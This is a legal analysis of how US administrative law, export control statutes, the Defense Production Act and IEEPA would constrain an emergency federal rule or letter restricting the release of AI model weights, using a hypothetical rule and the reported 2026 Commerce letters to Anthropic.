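# Administrative law limits on emergency US federal rules restricting the release of AI model weights

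## How federal rules are made, and what an emergency rule on model weights would have to do

Federal agencies, rather than Congress directly, write much of the detailed US law that binds companies. They publish more than 2,000 final regulations in an average year, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) sets how agencies make those rules and how courts review them. By default, an agency publishes a draft, takes public comments, and responds to them before the rule binds anyone.

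An agency that wanted to stop a developer from publishing a powerful AI model next week would not have time to take public comments. It would have to skip them, or act under a statute that does not require them, and then defend its action in court.

### Why nobody can take back published weights

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The leading US labs have traditionally kept their weights private, running the models on their own servers and selling access to them (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*). In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model without the developer's permission.

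A lab that keeps its weights can block a user, patch a safeguard or withdraw the model. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models worldwide after a Commerce Department letter required a licence for foreign access (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Once weights are released, a hosting site can delete its copy and a court can order the developer to stop distributing them, but nobody can patch or withdraw the copies people have already made, or block anyone from using them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that users can get around a released model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or jailbreaking (prompts written to defeat the safeguards).

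This makes wrongly allowing a release much worse than wrongly delaying one. If the government holds up a harmless release for a few months, the developer loses time and perhaps customers, and researchers go without a tool until the ban is lifted. If it allows the release of a model that thousands of people use to learn how to break into hospital networks, no later rule can undo the harm. The government can act usefully only before the upload, and officials may learn of the danger only days earlier, for example from a test of a model whose release date the developer has already announced. The ordinary procedure adds to the problem, because publishing a proposed ban gives every developer a reason to release models before it takes effect.

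The argument assumes that the weights add something to what people can already download; if comparable weights are on the internet, a ban would achieve very little. Open release also has benefits. Özcan and colleagues credit it with enabling research and widening access, and Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" even though it argues that their developers should have to reduce the risks. Irreversibility is a reason for an agency to decide before release, but the agency would still need evidence that a particular release is dangerous.

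### Agencies have only the power a statute gives them

Agencies get their authority to regulate from statutes and may not exceed it, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013). In some cases the President can delegate an existing presidential power to an agency, but an executive order cannot create a new power.

The APA governs procedure, so an agency that follows every step it requires still cannot ban anything that the agency's own statute does not let it ban. An agency with clear power over a subject can also lose in court because it skipped a step. The APA's procedures are only the default. Congress can write different ones into an agency's own statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* notes, and it has done so for export controls.

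### Notice and comment, step by step

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the default procedure, called notice and comment. Presidents and Congress have since added to it, and an important rule now goes through roughly the following steps.

1. The agency drafts the rule. If the rule is "significant", the agency sends the draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews regulations for the White House. This step comes from Executive Order 12866 of 1993, not from the APA. Reviews generally finish within 90 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), and OIRA can extend one once, by 30 days.
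2. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must cite the legal authority for the rule and give either its terms or a description of the issues. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.
3. Anyone may send in written data, views or arguments. The APA sets no minimum period. Agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days, and sometimes 180 or more for a complex rule; the 1993 order recommends at least 60.
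4. The agency considers what came in. It may not simply count the comments for and against, and has to decide on the whole record of comments, data and expert opinion. If it then wants to make major changes, it may have to publish a fresh proposal.
5. A significant rule goes back to OIRA for a second review.
6. The agency publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. In practice this means a long preamble that answers the main criticisms and explains why the agency rejected the alternatives.
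7. The rule waits. The APA requires at least 30 days between publication and the effective date. For a "major" rule, meaning one with large economic effects, the Congressional Review Act makes it 60, which gives Congress time to strike the rule down.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how the government might restrict dangerous AI, think a licensing rule for AI models would almost certainly count as significant. For such a rule, two full OIRA reviews, a 60-day comment period and a 60-day wait add up to 300 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule or read the comments. Without OIRA review, the shortest usual comment period and wait still add up to 60 days.

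In practice, rulemaking takes longer. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* found a median of 401 days from first official mention to final publication for 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014. In 2009, GAO reported an average of about four years across 16 case studies. According to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, economically significant rules took an average of 4.4 years when the agency also asked for comments before drafting a proposal, about twice as long as without that extra round. Part of the gap between the Cato and GAO figures is statistical, because a few rules that take a decade raise an average but barely change a median, and 16 case studies is a small sample.

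The Cato Institute argues that the system is not slow and that agencies hurry when the White House wants them to. It points to 61 major rules that the administration finished by the end of 2012 under the 2010 banking and health care laws. That is fast for rulemaking, but still too slow for an official who must act within a week.

Most of the exceptions to Section 553 concern matters such as government contracts, grants, internal organization and statements of policy, which don't much resemble a ban on publishing software. Two others are more likely to help an agency that wants to act quickly. The foreign affairs exemption exempts rules from Section 553 if they involve a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. The good cause exemption applies when an agency finds, and explains in the rule, that notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public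 interest". An agency can also cite good cause to drop the 30-day wait.

### Rules and orders

All of this applies to rules, but agencies also issue orders, and the difference matters a good deal to anyone who wants to move quickly. Roughly, a rule binds a class of people for the future, as a ban on releasing any model above a certain size would. An order decides the position of a named party, as when an agency refuses to let one lab release one model.

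The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, defines a rule as an agency statement of "general or particular applicability and future effect", so in principle a rule can cover a single company. It defines an order as the final outcome of any matter other than rulemaking, and expressly includes licensing.

Orders can be much quicker to issue than rules. The APA requires a trial-like hearing before an order only where another statute requires the agency to decide on a formal record after a hearing. Otherwise, the agency can often issue one with few procedural steps. But an order binds only the company it names, so it does not cover a developer the agency has not heard of or a business partner that holds a copy of the same weights.

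### The law in December 2026

No export control entry for model weights is in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls on civilian technology, created one, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025 and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Even before its removal, the entry would not have restricted an open-weight release, because it covered only certain closed models and excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes this gap at length.

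No statute expressly requires a licence to release a model. Mark and Scher reviewed the existing sources of authority in September 2025 and concluded that no agency could restrict the publication of open weights without a new law, which Congress has not since passed. Their finding is more persuasive because they favour such restrictions.

The government instead has a voluntary arrangement. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models 30 days before other partners get them. The order invokes no statute and disclaims any mandatory licensing, and Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would have quickly blocked a mandatory version. The administration had not published the details by mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a licensing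 system in all but name. If that is right, the system still leaves a large gap in its coverage of weight releases, because US companies' open-weight models are reportedly exempt, according to Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*.

Political pressure during 2026 has mostly concerned Chinese open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations responded with a letter against broad restrictions, according to the legal publication Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List, Commerce's list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods.

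### The example rule

An emergency rule on open weights would be new, so the easiest way to see how the law would apply is to imagine one. Suppose federal testers find that a model due for open release in six days can break into well-defended computer networks with little human help. An agency responds with the following rule (the "example rule").

- The threshold: the rule covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A figure like this is easy to check, but it is a rough stand-in for danger, since a smaller model can be the more harmful one.
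- The ban: nobody may publish the weights of a covered model.
- The licence: a developer may apply for permission, and the agency grants it unless release would seriously endanger national security.
- The effective date: the day of publication in the Federal Register, with no comments beforehand and no waiting period.
- The time limit: the rule lapses after 180 days.
- The penalty: whatever the underlying statute provides for violations, because an agency cannot invent penalties of its own.

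A court might well look more favorably on the rule because the 180-day limit makes it seem modest. But 180 days is less than half the median time the Cato Institute found for a major rule. An agency that planned to write a permanent rule through the ordinary process during the pause would have to work unusually fast or renew the emergency.

The rule comes in two versions. In the export version, BIS issues it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Export controls restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders, and Cremean (2026) describes ECRA as central to the government's effort to balance AI innovation against security. The export version treats posting weights on the open internet as an export because people abroad can download them. Although it formally bans only sending weights out of the country, it also stops publication at home, since a developer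 has no practical way to publish to Americans only. Violations carry civil and criminal penalties, and ECRA exempts BIS from most of the APA.

In the domestic version, a different agency forbids publishing the weights to anyone, under a general statute that Congress wrote for another purpose. The APA applies in full. This version more accurately describes what the government wants, but it is probably harder to defend.

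The form of the example rule is plausible. The BIS rule of November 2026 that removed ECCN 4E091 also set a computing threshold for data centres that serve Chinese companies and required a licence for chips going to data centres above it. The rule took effect on the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards.

A developer challenging the example rule and the government lawyers defending it would argue about whether the agency had to hear from the public first, whether anyone can sue, and whether a court can act before the 180 days run out. They would also dispute whether the agency's reasons were good enough, given what it knew when it issued the rule, and whether Congress gave it this power.

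Until 2024, courts deciding whether Congress had authorized a rule accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. This practice was called *Chevron* deference, after a 1984 Supreme Court case. The Court ended it in *Loper Bright*, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that asserts a power of vast economic or political significance must also point to clear authorization from Congress.

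## Statutes that take export and defence rules out of the Administrative Procedure Act

Congress has exempted rules made under some statutes from notice and comment, so an agency using one of those statutes does not have to justify skipping it. Whether an emergency rule on model weights needs that justification therefore depends on which statute the agency invoked.

Section 559 of the APA lets a later statute displace the Act only if it does so expressly. Courts therefore rely on the statute's exact words and do not infer an exemption just because the subject is serious.

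### What ECRA removes

Section 4821(a) of title 50 exempts BIS's work under the export control part of ECRA from most of the APA (sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5). Section 553 requires notice and comment and the 30-day wait. Sections 554 to 558 govern hearings, licences and sanctions. Sections 701 to 706 cover judicial review. They let someone harmed by an agency's action sue, and they direct the court to set the action aside if it is arbitrary, exceeds the statute or skips a required step.

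The loss of judicial review is the most serious consequence for a developer. The exceptions in Section 553 let an agency issue a rule without taking comments, but a developer can still challenge that rule in an ordinary APA suit. ECRA bars that suit too. A developer can still bring some narrower claims, chiefly that BIS violated the Constitution or acted with no legal power at all.

ECRA's exemption also removes two APA duties that would otherwise apply to the licence in the example rule: to decide an application within a reasonable time and to give brief reasons for a refusal. ECRA's policy provisions partly make up for this by calling for decisions ideally within 30 days and for openness about the reasons for a refusal, according to *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), an analysis by the law firm Akin Gump. But a developer still waiting on day 90 of a 180-day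 ban could not use the APA to make BIS decide.

The exemption covers sections 551 and 553 but not section 552, which still requires agencies to publish their general rules in the Federal Register. BIS therefore cannot bind every developer with a secret rule. Section 4821(c) also requires the President to notify one Senate and one House committee, with reasons, before any amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules BIS issues under ECRA. The section sets no minimum notice period, so a letter sent the day before would seem to be enough.

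White House review also applies, though the White House can speed it up. The Congressional Review Act applies too, and it imposes a 60-day wait on major rules. If the export version of the example rule counted as major, it could take effect on publication only if the agency found good cause or the President declared by executive order that the rule was necessary for national security or an emergency.

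Section 4821(a) has two exceptions, both concerning penalties. The first is section 4819(c)(2), under which BIS can impose a civil penalty only after a formal APA hearing. The second, section 4843(c), preserves the same hearing for the rules against joining foreign boycotts, which aren't relevant here. A developer who defied the example rule would therefore get a hearing, but only after publishing the weights. According to Akin Gump, the maximum civil fine under the 2018 Act is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, though a free download has no obvious transaction value. Wilful violations are crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Few companies would risk these penalties to challenge the rule.

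### ECRA's own comment period

Section 4821 lifts procedural requirements in title 5, but not those that Congress wrote into ECRA itself. One ECRA procedure that could cover AI models is in section 4817, titled *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* in the U.S. Code.

Subsection (a) requires the President to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" that identifies emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. Commerce, Defense, Energy and State take part. They must consider how far the technology has developed abroad, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would limit its spread. The process must also "include a notice and comment period".

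Subsection (b) requires the Secretary of Commerce to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a), including through interim controls". Its one example of an interim control is informing a person that an export needs a licence. The alternative to interim controls is "publishing additional regulations".

Congress defined neither "emerging" nor "foundational", but Akin Gump lists AI and machine learning among the technologies mentioned during debate on the bill. If model weights fall within section 4817, can BIS impose an interim control on them before seeking public comment?

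The government would argue that BIS can impose an interim control before taking public comments. An interim control is meant to keep things as they are while a longer process runs, and it would be of little use if BIS had to wait two months for comments first. The statute's example, a letter to one exporter, is a way to stop a particular shipment quickly. Akin Gump describes the clause similarly, giving an illustration in which BIS learns that a foreign company is about to obtain an uncontrolled technology through a joint venture and blocks the transfer without writing a general rule. The government could add that section 4817 requires the process to include a comment period but does not specify when, and that an "ongoing" process can take comments after a control as well as before it.

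A developer would answer that the clause covers only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", so an interim control has nothing to apply to until the agencies have completed the identification, including its comment period. Interim controls would still be useful, because BIS might need months after identifying a technology to write a detailed regulation, and a letter could control the technology in the meantime. The same Akin Gump analysis also supports this reading, since it describes public notice and an opportunity to comment as steps the government must provide before it imposes any new control under the section.

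In June 2026, after Commerce cited the interim-controls clause in its letter to Anthropic, four members of the House, two from each party, raised the developer's point with the department. They asked whether it had gone through the public notice process before identifying Anthropic's models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed to bypass that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce would use notice and comment if it extended the control to other developers. The members cited the wrong paragraph of section 4817 for the notice requirement, which is in (a)(2)(C).

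That last question matters most for the example rule, which would bind every developer above the threshold. Even if BIS can send one company a letter before the comment period, a general rule in the Federal Register looks much more like "publishing additional regulations" than like an interim control. The words "such as" leave BIS some room to call a temporary rule an interim control, but the developer has the stronger textual argument, and the government's argument is weakest for a general rule.

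### How BIS has used the section

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not followed a consistent practice for what it calls "Section 1758 technologies", after the section's number in the original Act. Its *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) both identified and controlled four of them, without a proposed rule: two semiconductor materials, a type of chip design software and a combustion technology for gas turbines. The controls on the materials and the combustion technology took effect on the day of publication. The software control took effect 60 days later, and BIS accepted comments only on that control.

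The preamble to that rule describes an identification process that drew on industry, advisory committees and other governments, but it does not mention a public comment period. If that process was lawful, BIS could probably identify and control model weights on the same day. However, BIS was then carrying out controls that the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, had agreed on eight months earlier. The example rule would be unilateral and would follow a few days of discussion inside the government.

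The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved much more slowly on machines that assemble peptides, the short chains of amino acids that include some toxins. It requested comments in September 2022, received five, and answered them the following April in its *Section 1758 Technology Export Controls on Instruments for the Automated Chemical Synthesis* (2023). That document was still a proposal, with another month for comments. BIS acknowledges in it that section 1758 requires the identification process to include notice and comment. A few pages later, BIS claims the exemption from the APA and says the rule would benefit from the new comment period. The two statements are consistent if the comment duty applies to identifying a technology and the exemption applies to the rule that then controls it. But on that reading, BIS cannot use the exemption to skip comments at the identification stage.

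The government could also cite its 2018 request for comments on AI, but that request is a poor substitute for a comment period on open weights. In November 2018, BIS asked the public about fourteen categories of emerging technology, including AI. Cremean recounts that the response was negative, with people objecting to blanket categories and wanting BIS to name specific technologies. The notice is also eight years old and asked about AI only in general. BIS ran a separate round of comments on the peptide machines even though they also fell within one of the fourteen categories.

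### Avoiding section 4817

BIS may not need section 4817, because it has long had a general power to impose controls for national security and foreign policy reasons. Akin Gump argues that section 4817 left that power intact and that Congress merely required the administration to make a special effort to do what it could already do. The text gives this argument some support, because section 4817 excludes several kinds of technology that the government already controls under other powers.

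BIS could also impose such a control through 0Y521, a holding category that the EAR have contained since 2012 for items that no other entry covers. BIS can add an item without a comment period, either because it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or for foreign policy reasons. The government must work to persuade allied countries to adopt the same control within three years. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use this category for AI models once it has set technical thresholds.

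If BIS has only six days to act, its general power is a safer choice than the specific procedure Congress wrote for emerging technologies. Where Congress has left an older power in place alongside a new duty, an agency can usually choose between them. A developer would object that BIS should not be able to avoid the specific procedure by citing a different section, and courts often prefer a specific provision to a general one. But the developer would have to make that objection without the APA's judicial review.

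### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) gives the President powers over domestic industry for national defence, such as requiring companies to put government contracts first. It is the obvious statute to consider for an agency that wants to issue a domestic rule without meeting all of the APA's requirements, but probably none of its powers extends to banning a publication.

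Regulations under the Defense Production Act are exempt from sections 551 to 559 of title 5 and follow the procedure in 50 U.S.C. 4559 instead. The agency must publish the regulation in the Federal Register and take comments for at least 30 days. It must consider every comment and respond in writing when it publishes the final regulation.

The agency can waive the advance comment period on these terms:

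- The responsible officer finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances make compliance with such requirements impracticable".
- The regulation is temporary.
- The agency publishes that finding with the regulation, along with a brief statement of reasons, and allows at least 30 days for comments "before any regulation becomes final".

The DPA waiver is narrower than the APA's good cause exemption, which has two other grounds besides impracticability and is not limited to temporary rules. But the example rule comes close to meeting the waiver's terms, because a test result six days before a release is an urgent circumstance and a rule that lapses after 180 days is temporary. The agency would have to add the finding and the reasons. It might argue that it does not have to hold a comment period, because a rule that lapses never becomes final, but it would be safer to invite comments, and a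 30-day comment period fits easily within the 180 days.

The Defense Production Act's exemption from the APA does not extend past section 559, so the APA's judicial review provisions still apply. A developer could bring an ordinary suit and ask the court to examine the finding of urgency.

The DPA also has an expiry date, and section 4559 expires with it. In December 2025, Congress extended the Act to September 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). The government has kept using it since that date. On October 8 it announced up to $150 million for refineries under the Act (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and later that month the President invoked it again (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). These uses suggest,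 but don't prove, that Congress extended the Act again. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least two lapses in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. An agency planning to rely on section 4559 would need to confirm that it is still in force.

### Arms exports and emergency economic powers

The Arms Export Control Act governs weapons exports. The State Department administers the Act through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations and keeps a list of controlled items, the US Munitions List. ECRA expressly preserves the power to add to that list, so the government could in principle try to list a model's weights as a defence article.

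The Act contains no general exemption like section 4821. The department relies on its own regulations, which describe administering the Act as a foreign affairs function and therefore outside the APA's rulemaking and judicial review provisions. For rulemaking, this position depends on the foreign affairs exemption in section 553, and a court could reject that claim. The Act does expressly bar courts from reviewing the government's decision to designate an item as a defence article, which is the decision that would matter most to a developer whose weights had just been listed.

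Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President first declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad and issues an executive order that blocks or regulates certain transactions. Agencies, most often the Treasury office that runs sanctions, then write rules to carry out the order.

The APA's procedures apply to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not one. Massachusetts lost a House seat after the 1990 census and sued over how the Commerce Department had counted federal employees overseas. The Court held that the final decision belonged to the President, who sends the numbers to Congress. Out of respect for the separation of powers, it would not apply the APA to the President unless Congress had expressly said so. An executive order therefore needs no comment period, and nobody can challenge it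 under the APA, though constitutional claims remain possible.

This protection does not clearly extend to everyone who acts for the President. A rule that an agency writes to carry out an executive order is normally the agency's own action, so the APA applies unless the rule is exempt. Trial courts have disagreed about whether the protection covers officials who exercise the President's delegated power, for example in cases about permits for cross-border bridges and pipelines. An executive order that itself forbade the release of certain weights would be safer from an APA suit than one telling Commerce to write a rule forbidding it.

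IEEPA can support a whole licensing system. It was the legal basis for the EAR for most of the two decades before 2018, because the older export statute had lapsed and presidents renewed an emergency declaration every year to keep the rules in force. But IEEPA does not allow the government to restrict "informational materials", a term that may well cover published weights. Section 4817(b)(4) of ECRA forbids Commerce to use that section against technology covered by the same IEEPA provision. BIS can therefore avoid the limit only by relying on another part of ECRA, which gives it a second reason to prefer its general power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counts the limit as one that the EAR lack, which is only partly right.

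### The example rule under each statute

| Statute | Comments required first? | Emergency waiver | APA review in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General statute under the APA | Yes | Good cause | Yes |
| ECRA, general power | No | Not needed | No |
| ECRA, section 4817 | Yes, to identify a technology | Interim controls, if they can precede identification | No |
| Defense Production Act | Yes, at least 30 days | Yes, for temporary rules in urgent circumstances | Yes |
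| Arms Export Control Act | No, if the foreign affairs exemption applies | Good cause, if it does not | Not of a decision to list an item; otherwise disputed |
| IEEPA, President's own order | No | Not needed | No |
| IEEPA, agency rule under the order | Yes, unless the foreign affairs exemption applies | Good cause | Generally yes |

BIS could issue the export version within the six days. It would cite its general power and the holding category, get White House clearance, make sure the two committees had notice, and publish. If the rule counted as major, BIS would also need to deal with the 60-day wait. If BIS cited section 4817 instead, it would gain little and give the developer an argument about the missing comment period.

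None of these exemptions covers the domestic version of the rule, because it rests on a general statute. To issue it without comments, an agency would have to show good cause or bring it within the foreign affairs exemption, which is hard for a rule about publishing software at home. Issuing the rule under the Defense Production Act instead would let the agency waive the comment requirement, but the rule would still face full APA review, and that Act may not authorize the ban at all.

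The difference gives the government a strong incentive to describe any ban on open weights as an export control, even when it is really worried about someone in the United States attacking American hospitals.

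## Letters and requests to single companies in place of rules

BIS can stop an export without a rule by writing to tell a company that a particular export now needs a licence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to take two AI models off the market within hours. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request.

### How an is-informed letter works

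Several sections of Part 744 of the EAR let BIS "inform" a company that it needs a licence, and each section covers a particular danger, such as weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.22, on foreign military intelligence, requires a licence for any export that a company knows is going to the military intelligence service of China, Russia or one of several other countries. Under paragraph (b), BIS can also tell a company "individually by specific notice" that specific exports need a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that such a service will end up with the item.

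The letter needs no rulemaking because BIS is applying an existing general rule to one company. BIS created section 744.22 in January 2021 with *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) and gave the public about six weeks to comment. Under ECRA, BIS would not have to take comments in any case.

A letter also avoids most of the duties that ECRA leaves in place for rules. BIS does not have to publish it in the Federal Register, because it does not apply generally. The letter does not amend the EAR, so BIS does not have to notify the two congressional committees first. The Congressional Review Act excludes rules that apply only to particular parties, so there is no 60-day wait.

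A letter's licence requirement takes effect immediately (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026), and the government does not publish the letters. Commerce has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before announcing broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In August 2022, for example, BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its most advanced chips to China, and about six weeks later BIS issued an industry-wide rule. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) says that BIS is using the letters more often and that Nvidia received more in 2025.

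Section 744.22 covers "any item subject to the EAR", whether or not the item has its own entry on the control list, so BIS kept this power over model weights when it removed ECCN 4E091 in November. BIS also reviews licence applications under the section with a presumption of denial. This is much harsher than the example rule, which grants a licence unless release would seriously endanger national security.

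### The letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, as a public version of its Mythos model with added cybersecurity safeguards. The government had helped test it, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another company, reportedly Amazon, then showed officials a way around the safeguards.

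The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. In Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the bypass revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", the company needed a licence before exporting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any destination, or giving access to any "foreign person" anywhere, as Bloomberg reported in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees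 in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

Lutnick relied on section 744.22(b) of the EAR and on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, the interim-controls clause for emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the emerging-technology power. The letter mentioned the risk of diversion to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but according to Anthropic it gave no specific details.

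Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script was querying Fable 5 about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m., just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

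Lutnick relaxed the order in two steps. In a new letter on June 26, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organizations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, he credited the company with "significant progress" and noted that it had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. On June 30 he withdrew the controls, and access returned on July 1. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) reports that Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that switch users to weaker models more often.

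The models were offline for 18 days, and Commerce never published a rule or a finding. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, a week before Lutnick withdrew the order.

### Whether Commerce skipped a required step

The four House members who wrote to Lutnick on June 18 cited section 4817(b)(2)(B) when they asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and comment process. In the U.S. Code, that paragraph only lists what the Secretary must consider when choosing how strict a control should be, namely the lists of countries under export restrictions and the technology's likely uses and users. The process they asked about is in subsection (a), and the wrong citation does not weaken their question.

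The members' letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, also asked whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade them to lift the order, and whether open-weight models that remained unrestricted had the same capability. If those models did, the order's benefits would have been much smaller than its burdens.

BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that no such review was required (S&P Global, 2026). He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but that BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. He also denied that the decision rested on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and pointed to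 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in another part of Commerce.

Kessler's answer works for section 744.22, which does not require BIS to consult anyone, but it works less well for section 4817. Under that section, the government uses the interagency process to identify emerging technologies, not to review licence applications, and the statute names State, Defense and Energy as participants. If those departments took no part, Commerce has to argue that it can impose an interim control before a technology is identified, which is the weaker reading of the text.

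Commerce could drop section 4817 and rely on section 744.22 alone, but it would then have trouble justifying a worldwide order, because section 744.22 concerns the military intelligence services of particular countries. Harvard Law Review calls the provision an odd choice for an order against all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown considers a licence requirement this broad unprecedented on these grounds, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. The government's best reply is that section 744.22 covers "diversion" as well as direct sales, and an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere. This is a reasonable argument for controls on anonymous accounts, but it is much less convincing for Anthropic's own engineers, whose identities the company knew.

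Section 744.22 requires very little procedure but applies only to a limited set of end users. Section 4817 can support a broader control, but it requires a process that Commerce apparently did not follow. Citing both in the same letter does not obviously solve either problem.

Anthropic said in its June 12 statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

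### When a series of letters becomes a rule

Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained at the hearing that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Representative Keith Self, a Republican, also asked whether the agency should do more rulemaking. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

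In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947), the Supreme Court left agencies mostly free to choose between making policy by general rule and making it case by case. But an agency cannot avoid rulemaking just by putting a general rule inside an individual decision. The National Labor Relations Board had announced in one case that employers must give unions a list of workers' names and addresses before an election, but it applied the requirement only to future elections. When the requirement reached the Court in *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969), most of the justices thought the Board should have used rulemaking. The company still lost because the Board had also directly ordered it to hand over its list.

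By the same reasoning, the number of letters BIS sends matters less than how it decides to send them. If BIS tests each model and writes only to developers whose models can break into well-defended networks, it is probably deciding individual cases, even if it sends a dozen letters. If it sends the same letter to every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, without examining the models, it has issued the example rule through letters. The case is harder to classify if officials test each model but apply an unpublished standard that every developer has to meet.

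If a developer won the argument that the letters are a rule, BIS would have to publish the rule and notify the committees. The win would not by itself restore the comment period, because ECRA exempts BIS from notice and comment for rules as well as orders. The duty to publish would not help the developer much either, because section 552 lets an agency enforce an unpublished rule against someone who had actual notice of it, and anyone who received a letter had notice.

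The argument would be more useful in two other ways. First, a general standard for AI models looks like a decision to control a technology, which supports the claim that BIS had to identify the technology under section 4817 and take comments. Second, members of Congress can ask GAO whether an agency action counts as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If GAO says yes, Congress can pass a resolution to overturn it, although the President can veto the resolution.

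The known facts of 2026 do not amount to a rule of this kind. Rozenshtein noted reports in mid-June that the government had no plans to control other models with comparable abilities. Two weeks later, Lee (2026) argued in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's wait for government approval showed a new policy for the whole industry. OpenAI was responding to a request, which has no legal force of its own, though Lee may well be right about how the government was behaving.

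### Requests and the voluntary framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that Section 3 directs the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and then a framework through which developers can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that an earlier draft set the early access period at 90 days instead of 30, and argues that participation is mandatory in practice, whatever the order says.

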